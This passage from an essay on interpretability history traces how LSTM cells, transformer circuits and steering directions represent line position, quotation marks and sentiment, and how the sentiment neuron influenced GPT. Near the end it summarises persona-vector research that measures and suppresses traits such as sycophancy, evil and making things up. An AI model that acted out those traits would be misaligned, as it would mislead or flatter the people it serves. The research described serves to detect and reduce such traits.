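To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count directions from one early layer and measured the loss on the next token. The loss rose a lot only when the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A similar test is missing for the sentiment cell.

They also changed the count directly. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Making this substitution only within the six count directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same kind of substitution worked for the number of characters remaining. These substitutions are more precise than holding the sentiment cell at +1 or −1, because each inserted value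 is typical of some real position in a line. However, they were tested on only one example, while the ablation was tested on many.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to find ways to fool the model, which they call "visual illusions". Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters @@, which mark positions in files that list code changes. Inserting @@ into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely token. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, such as >> and }}. Strings that drew away more of the counting heads' attention also tended to change the prediction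 more, as expected if the model relies on those heads.

Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or what it does when the next word has several tokens.

The LSTM cell that decays after each line break doesn't need this machinery, because with a fixed line width the output layer can apply a threshold to one number. But the methods may exaggerate the contrast, since Karpathy and colleagues looked at cells one at a time and never tested whether other cells also encode the position. Gurnee and colleagues don't cite that paper in the 2026 archival version of their work, although the LSTM line counter is an obvious precedent. For LSTMs, they cite the 2016 study of length in translation networks by Shi, Knight and Yuret, and a 2019 paper on counting.

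### Line counting in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers five families of models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. They also fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count.

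| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² for the count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (four sizes) | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |

The GPT-2 probe result is for one model. Size alone does not explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 scored 44 points below the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more. The probes for the two Pythia models are about equally good, even though one model breaks lines far better than the other, so a count that a probe can read is not enough for good line breaking.

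In the stronger models, the average activations again form a smooth curve ordered by position, and three directions capture 94% to 98% of the variance. This supports the finding about the shape. But the experiment used only one line width, so the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count. A probe for one is also a probe for the other, so the experiment can't separate the two quantities, which Gurnee and colleagues distinguished in Haiku. T-Tech also did not ablate or change anything.

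In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened in Llama-3.1-8B by training a small set of added weights without showing the model the correct line breaks. The training objective only pulled the internal representation of each count towards an ideal helix. The average error over widths of up to 300 characters fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct output reduced it to 4.6.

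This is good evidence that the representation of the count is connected to the behaviour, but the improved shape may not account for all the gain. When Todd and colleagues transferred an ideal shape into the original model, without the other effects of training, the model did not improve as much as it did with training.

### Choosing the closing quotation mark

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how a transformer closes a string in Python code. Unlike in standard training, the researchers, working at OpenAI, set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units.

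A Python string can begin with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. Gao and colleagues gave the model code with an open string and compared the probabilities of the two possible closing marks. They then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task, fixing everything else at its average value over the training text. They found a circuit of 12 nodes (neurons or other individual channels) and nine connections.

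In the first layer of the quote-tracking circuit, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query is the same positive number at every token, so it attends to the opening mark. It copies the mark's type to the current token, where the model uses it to choose the matching closing mark.

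As an example with invented numbers, suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 8 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0. The weight on the opening mark is then $e^8/(e^8 + 20)$, or 0.993. If a double mark has the value +1 and a single mark −1, the head outputs about +0.99 or −0.99. The distance to the opening mark doesn't matter here, and even with 100 other tokens the output is about ±0.97. In the hand-built LSTM cell, by contrast, the record of the quotation passes through the gates at every character and weakens slightly each time.

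Gao and colleagues used ablation to test whether the circuit was sufficient and necessary for the task. The model still did the task when they left only the circuit intact, and did much worse when they ablated only the circuit. Nobody ran either test on the 2015 quote cell. These ablations fixed units at their average values, which is a fairly gentle test. A stricter test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant unit with values drawn from other text, and in early experiments this was much harder for the circuits to pass.

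The task is also narrower than the one the quote cell seems to perform. The model only has to choose between two kinds of ending where the string is about to end, so it does not need to track at every token whether the text is inside a string. It also does not need to work out whether a mark opens or closes a quotation, which is the difficulty with straight quotation marks, because the task uses tokens that join the opening mark to a left parenthesis and the closing mark to a right one.

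The same paper describes a circuit for nested lists with a weakness that an LSTM counter would not have. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so one open bracket in 10 tokens gives the same value, 0.1, as two in 20. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough nested list would fool the model, and it did. Dense transformers of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they also use something like an average.

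Sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training maps between their internal states. Changing the sparse model's quote-type channel from "double" to "single", and passing the change through the map, made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This shows that the ordinary model's output depends on something corresponding to the quote type, but not that it stores the type in one neuron. The readable neurons in the sparse model's circuit are partly a product of sparse training.

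A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### One direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that one direction in the residual stream of ordinary transformers captures most of a text's sentiment, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. To test whether the models use this direction, they removed it while a model classified sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank without any training on the task. The model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. For example, a model that had been right 90% of the time would drop to about 60%.

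This is a stronger test than deleting the 2017 cell from a classifier's inputs, because nobody retrained anything to compensate. But it gives less evidence about how much the direction helps predict ordinary text.

The model also stores some sentiment information at tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas. Tigges and colleagues call this summarization. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 36%, nearly half of the loss from removing it at every token. At a comma, the model already has information about the preceding phrase, so later tokens can attend to the comma instead of to every word in the phrase.

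The 2017 cell behaves similarly, in that its value often shifts at the ends of sentences and phrases, where no new opinion appears. Both kinds of network seem to compute the sentiment of a stretch of text when it is complete. In the LSTM, the result replaces or adjusts the cell's value, so a later sentence can overwrite it. In the transformer, each comma has its own summary, and later tokens can draw on several of them. This could help with long reviews, where the LSTM's final state mostly reflects the last few sentences, but the treebank's sentences are too short to test this.

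### From sentiment to emotions

Newer work mostly divides sentiment into separate emotions. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) defines emotion neurons as a set of neurons, rather than a single unit, that respond selectively to particular emotions, and traces the idea to Radford and colleagues. It cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that found such neurons in Llama models, where their distribution varies with model size.

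Sparse autoencoders give even larger counts. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) identifies 986 features for fear in English text. To steer a model towards fear, the researchers combined 45 of them into one direction. The count of 986 doesn't measure how complex the model's representation of fear is. Gurnee and colleagues needed ten features to describe the single curve on which Haiku counts characters, and they warn that feature dictionaries can split a simple structure into many pieces. A larger dictionary might divide fear into even more features without any change in the model.

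The steering results are more informative than the number of features. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026), steering with selected autoencoder features improved the recognition of disgust and surprise, the two emotions that models recognised least well, in all seven models tested. An improvement is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, which almost any disturbance can cause. But like overwriting the sentiment cell, steering doesn't show that the models normally rely on these features.

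In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger commercial model. They wanted to understand why models sometimes appear to react emotionally and whether this matters for safety. A network trained on reviews, like the one from 2017, benefits from representing the reviewer's opinion. According to Anthropic, a modern assistant has a further use for emotion concepts because its training pushes it to act like a character with human-like traits.

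### Where each property sits

| Property | In the recurrent networks | In the transformers | Tests on the transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a line | One cell that decays after each break | A curve in about six dimensions | Ablation, substituted counts and misleading characters in Haiku; training towards an ideal helix in Llama |
| Quotation marks | One cell that stays on inside a quotation | A circuit with two neurons and one attention head, in a weight-sparse model | Ablation of the circuit, and of everything outside it |
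| Sentiment | One cell, with further information spread over many | One direction, partly read from commas | Removal of the direction during classification |

The evidence is strongest for line length, because several different interventions on Haiku gave consistent results and the basic shape also appears in open models, though the full account of how the heads compute it so far comes from one model. The quote circuit is the most completely described, down to individual weights, but in a network built to be easy to interpret. For sentiment, there is good evidence that a single direction matters, but much less about how a model computes it.

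The difference between one cell and one direction may be smaller than it looks, since a cell is itself a direction. Sentiment runs from bad to good, so one number can represent it in either kind of network. A line position that the model must compare with a variable width is harder to represent with one number, at least if attention does the comparing. Training an LSTM on text with many line widths would test whether attention is the reason. If the LSTM still counted line position in a single cell, the transformer's curve would be a consequence of attention, but if the count spread over several cells, the task would explain the curve better than the architecture does.

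## What did later interpretability research take from these findings?

At the end of their 2017 paper, Radford and colleagues cite earlier work by Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei that found units indicating position in a line or whether the text is inside a quotation. They write that the sentiment unit is in many ways "just a scaled up example of the same phenomena".

"Scaled up" accurately describes the networks, since the sentiment network has over 60 times as many weights as the largest LSTMs of 2015 and learned from far more text. The phrase is harder to justify for the cells, because a person can write a one-line rule for tracking straight quotation marks, but nobody can write one for whether a reviewer is pleased.

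Sutskever has since said in an interview that the sentiment neuron appeared when the team went from about 500 cells to about 4,000. He theorizes that a larger network runs out of syntax to model and has to start modeling meaning. The 2017 paper has no results for a 500-cell network, so his comparison can't be checked against published numbers. Results from Denk's smaller runs also suggest that size helps, but Carvalho found a sentiment cell in an LSTM with 2,048 cells, so there may be no sharp threshold.

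The team reports that they found the sentiment neuron because their classifier used so few units, so the citation doesn't mean they went looking for a cell like the quote cell.

### The first GPT

The sentiment neuron's best-documented influence was on language modelling. When OpenAI announced the first GPT in June 2018, it presented the method as a follow-up to the sentiment neuron work. Radford and Sutskever wrote the paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, with Karthik Narasimhan and Tim Salimans.

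| | Sentiment network (2017) | First GPT (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One-layer multiplicative LSTM | 12-layer transformer |
| Reads | Bytes | Tokens |
| Training text | 38 billion bytes of product reviews | About 7,000 books, roughly 5 billion bytes |
| Use of labels | Fits a classifier to fixed cell values | Adjusts the whole network to each task |
| Treebank accuracy, two classes | 91.8% | 91.3% |

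The choice of books to train GPT is surprising, because a year earlier Radford and colleagues had thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained mostly on romance and fantasy to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. Steven Levy's *Wired* profile of OpenAI, excerpted in Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), describes the books as unpublished and often romance, fantasy or adventure.

They were arguably still right about sentiment. The best treebank result the GPT paper lists for comparison is 93.2%, from a larger, sparse version of the review-trained LSTM. But GPT set new records on nine of the 12 datasets in the paper, most of which have nothing to do with reviews. The sentiment network had been weak outside reviews.

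Part of GPT's gain came from the transformer architecture. When the GPT team replaced the transformer with an LSTM of 2,048 units, the average score across tasks fell by 5.6 points. In 2017, Radford and colleagues had suggested handling long documents with a recurrent network that works on several timescales at once. Attention made the need for such a network less urgent. Radford told Levy that he made more progress in two weeks with the transformer than in the previous two years.

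To test what GPT had learned about sentiment before any fine-tuning, the GPT team added the word "very" to the end of a sentence and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. This test uses only the model's output, so it works equally well however the network stores sentiment. The team kept the idea that next-token prediction teaches useful features, but no longer tried to read them from a single unit.

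### What the founders say about it

Sutskever has been the most explicit about the neuron's importance. In March 2023, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, interviewed him at the company's GTC conference. In the edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever recalls that one of OpenAI's two big early ideas was reinforcement learning. The other was that compressing data well would lead to unsupervised learning, because a network can only compress text well by extracting the "hidden secrets" in it.

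Sutskever calls the sentiment neuron "very influential, especially in our thinking" and the "precursor to GPT-1", and credits Radford with many of the advances. Huang suggests that the result showed where to get training data without labels. Sutskever replies that the harder part was seeing why to train a network to predict the next token at all.

Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, told a similar story that month at the SXSW festival. Yao (2023), in *The Story Behind ChatGPT*, reports him saying that the company let Radford do whatever he wanted with language "while we were off to investigate serious projects". The model Radford trained on Amazon reviews was then found to contain a state-of-the-art sentiment classifier, which Brockman took as evidence that such models could learn meaning as well as syntax. "We just knew we had to push and push," he said. TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman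 traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025) summarises a later interview in which he again traced OpenAI's approach to this experiment.

These recollections date from after the approach had succeeded, so they probably make the path look straighter than it was. In the 2017 blog post, which Sutskever and Brockman co-wrote, OpenAI said only that training large next-step-prediction models "may be a good approach", and proposed trying video as well as text. Brockman also credits the company's faith in scale to its work on the video game Dota 2. On Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, he says that OpenAI first really saw the effect of scale in that project, where the team kept doubling the number of processor cores and performance kept doubling with it.

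The two accounts are compatible. The sentiment result suggested what to train a language model on, and Dota suggested that it was worth using far more computing power. The 2018 announcement also shows that the founders did not come up with the link to GPT afterwards.

It is less clear that the neuron mattered, rather than the accuracy. Brockman's story at SXSW is about a classifier. The case for next-token prediction would have been just as strong if the network had spread sentiment over 500 cells and still reached 91.8% on the treebank. But a single named cell made the result easier to understand and remember, which may have mattered inside a small company.

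### Looking for neurons, 2020 to 2023

Interpretability researchers were more interested in the unit itself. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI proposed that image networks contain understandable features, that the weights between features form understandable "circuits", and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. They noted that researchers disagreed about whether meaningful neurons existed. Some took them for granted and had built a small literature on them that includes the 2015 and 2017 papers. Others thought the apparent examples were mistakes.

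"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" answered sceptics of interpretable units by tracing the connections between units. A car detector in an image classifier, for example, has positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field of view and from a wheel detector in the lower part, which is how one would build a car detector by hand. Neither Karpathy's team nor Radford's traced which connections made their cells respond as they did. The closest equivalent for recurrent networks is Lakretz and colleagues' analysis of the weights into units that track grammatical number.

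The third proposal resembles a point in the ICLR 2018 version of the sentiment paper. There, Radford and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Li and colleagues, which found that image classifiers with different random starting weights can learn the same features, and they describe their second sentiment unit as a sign of the same convergence in a language model. The resemblance doesn't show that the circuits researchers got the idea from recurrent networks, since they could more easily have drawn on the result from image classifiers.

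Radford also co-wrote *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), which examines CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One unit responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". Others respond to emotions in faces, drawings and words. Like the sentiment cell, each of these units responds to a meaning that appears in many forms.

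The team also showed that this affects the model's output. When they stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. This tests the whole model, though, and doesn't show which units are responsible.

The clearest citation is in Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition*, which lists interpretable neurons in recurrent networks, alongside those in image networks, among the observations that motivated its theory. The theory was meant to explain why some units respond to one thing while many others respond to several unrelated things. The recurrent cells were examples of the first kind, so the theory is partly an attempt to explain when to expect units like the sentiment neuron.

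### Automated explanations and their scores

By 2023, the main limit on interpreting units was human labour, because someone had to examine each one, as Karpathy had, and large models have hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, including Sutskever, instead used GPT-4 to examine all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL.

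In this method, GPT-4 first reads passages in which a neuron is strongly active and writes a short explanation, such as "references to months". Then, given only the explanation and some text, it guesses how active the neuron is at each token. The explanation's score is essentially the correlation between these guesses and the neuron's actual activations.

An invented example shows how the score treats an explanation that is too broad. Suppose a neuron is fully active on 10 tokens out of 100 and silent on the rest, and the explanation leads GPT-4 to predict full activity on 20 tokens, including the right 10. The correlation is

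$$\frac{10 \times 80 - 10 \times 0}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 10 \times 90}} = \frac{800}{1200} \approx 0.67$$

so an explanation that is wrong half the time it predicts activity still gets a respectable score. Karpathy's quote cell never had any score, so even an imperfect one was progress.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. The team reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and scores were worse in later layers. According to Willison (2023), in *9th May 2023*, the team also clustered the explanations and had GPT-4 name each cluster.

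A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that it has one and GPT-4 failed to find it. High-scoring explanations can also be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about and found high error rates and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

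Researchers have mostly kept automatic labelling, but since late 2023 they have usually applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) also replaced the scoring step, which took a lot of compute. They give a model a feature's explanation and ask which of several passages should activate the feature, instead of having the model guess a value for every token. This made it practical to score very large numbers of explanations, but the sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues suggest caution about high scores here too.

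Rereading Karpathy's post in 2025, Thomas called the section on neurons amazing and added "good luck doing that with an LLM". The 2023 scores support his doubt about people inspecting neurons by eye. Arora and colleagues later found that about 100 feed-forward neurons control subject–verb agreement, which suggests that small groups of neurons can still be useful when researchers choose them by their effects rather than by how well a short phrase describes them.

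### From setting a cell to adding a direction

Other researchers were already working on controlled text generation when Radford and colleagues published their work on the sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues cite two other studies from 2017, by Hu and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, that designed models to separate the content of a text from attributes such as its sentiment or tense. They were curious whether their sentiment unit could do a similar job in a model not designed for it.

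Later steering methods generalise the operation from a unit to a direction. Let $h$ be a model's internal state at some point in the text and $v$ a direction of length 1. The state's component along $v$ is $v \cdot h$, and to fix it at a value $\beta$ one computes

$$h \leftarrow h + (\beta - v \cdot h)\,v$$

If $v$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, this sets unit $j$ to $\beta$ and leaves the others alone, which is the 2017 experiment. A simpler and more common method is to add the same amount every time:

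$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Fixing a component's value and adding a vector can have quite different effects. Suppose the component normally lies between −1 and 1. Fixing it at −1 moves a state at +1 down by 2 and doesn't change a state that is already at −1. Adding $-2v$ moves both states down by 2, which puts the second at −3, far outside the normal range. Such extreme values are one reason strong steering tends to produce broken text.

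The larger change is in how researchers find $v$. Radford's team fitted a classifier to labelled reviews, and their approach depended on one cell standing out. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2 XL on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one internal state from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model generated text. This needs no training, and the feature does not have to line up with a single cell. The method resembles arithmetic with word vectors more than it does the sentiment neuron work. A single pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate of $v$, so later versions average the difference over hundreds of pairs.

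The later work most similar to the 2017 experiment is probably *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues fixed a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to claim to be the bridge. Both experiments held one interpretable value at an extreme, but in the 2024 experiment that value came from a second network trained to find such features.

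### Traits, personas and better measurements

Recent work steers towards character traits rather than the tone of a review. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A language model then writes pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The persona vector is the difference between the average internal states for responses that show the trait and for those that don't.

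Subtracting the vector while the model writes reduces the trait but also somewhat reduces the model's general ability. Measuring the model's state along the vector before it answers helps predict when the trait is about to appear. The researchers also add the vector during further training on bad data. The idea is that if the added vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to change the weights to produce it, and the vector can be removed afterwards. This prevented much of the unwanted change with less damage to the model's abilities.

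*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal states of models playing hundreds of characters and finds that the main direction of variation separates the usual helpful assistant from the rest. The researchers intervene only when the state drifts too far from the assistant's end, past a set threshold, and then move it back to that threshold. The model runs undisturbed most of the time, whereas the 2017 experiment overrode the cell at every byte, even when its value was already right.

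Methods for measuring the effects of steering have changed at least as much. Radford and colleagues printed ten samples, and two years later Adelani and colleagues used a separate classifier to score the results of steering. In the persona study, a language model scores each response for the trait from 0 to 100, and a standard knowledge test measures how much steering reduces the model's ability. A language model used as a judge has its own biases, but this is much better than reading a handful of samples.

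Steering has not always done well when measured more carefully. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by whether the steered text contains the intended concept, still follows the instruction and is still fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that changed the model's internal state. The 2017 sentiment network couldn't follow instructions, so there was more reason to steer it through its internal state.

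### Did the neurons lead researchers astray?

The recurrent papers directly influenced GPT and the theory of superposition. Steering uses similar operations, but there is little evidence that the papers influenced it. The papers could be read as early versions of today's methods, or as the start of a search for single meaningful neurons that later researchers had to correct, but both readings would mean the papers had a lot of influence.

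The search for interpretable units began before these findings. Radford and colleagues cite a study by Quoc Le and colleagues, first presented in 2012, of a network trained on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its units could detect faces with about 82% accuracy. They also cite a 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found object detectors in networks trained only to recognise scenes. Researchers studying images would very likely have continued to examine single neurons even without the LSTM findings.

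The second reading is more convincing as an account of how the results were presented. The terms "sentiment neuron" and "direct dial" suggest that a network represents a concept in a single unit, as does the "almost all" claim that Donnelly and Roegiest disputed. Researchers still write about "emotion neurons", but they now mean sets of neurons.

Still, much of the correction generalized the original idea. A researcher who steers a model along a persona vector in 2026 assumes, as Radford and colleagues did, that a high-level property can correspond to one number inside a network and that changing the number will change the text. Later research dropped the assumption that individual units are the best place to look for that number.
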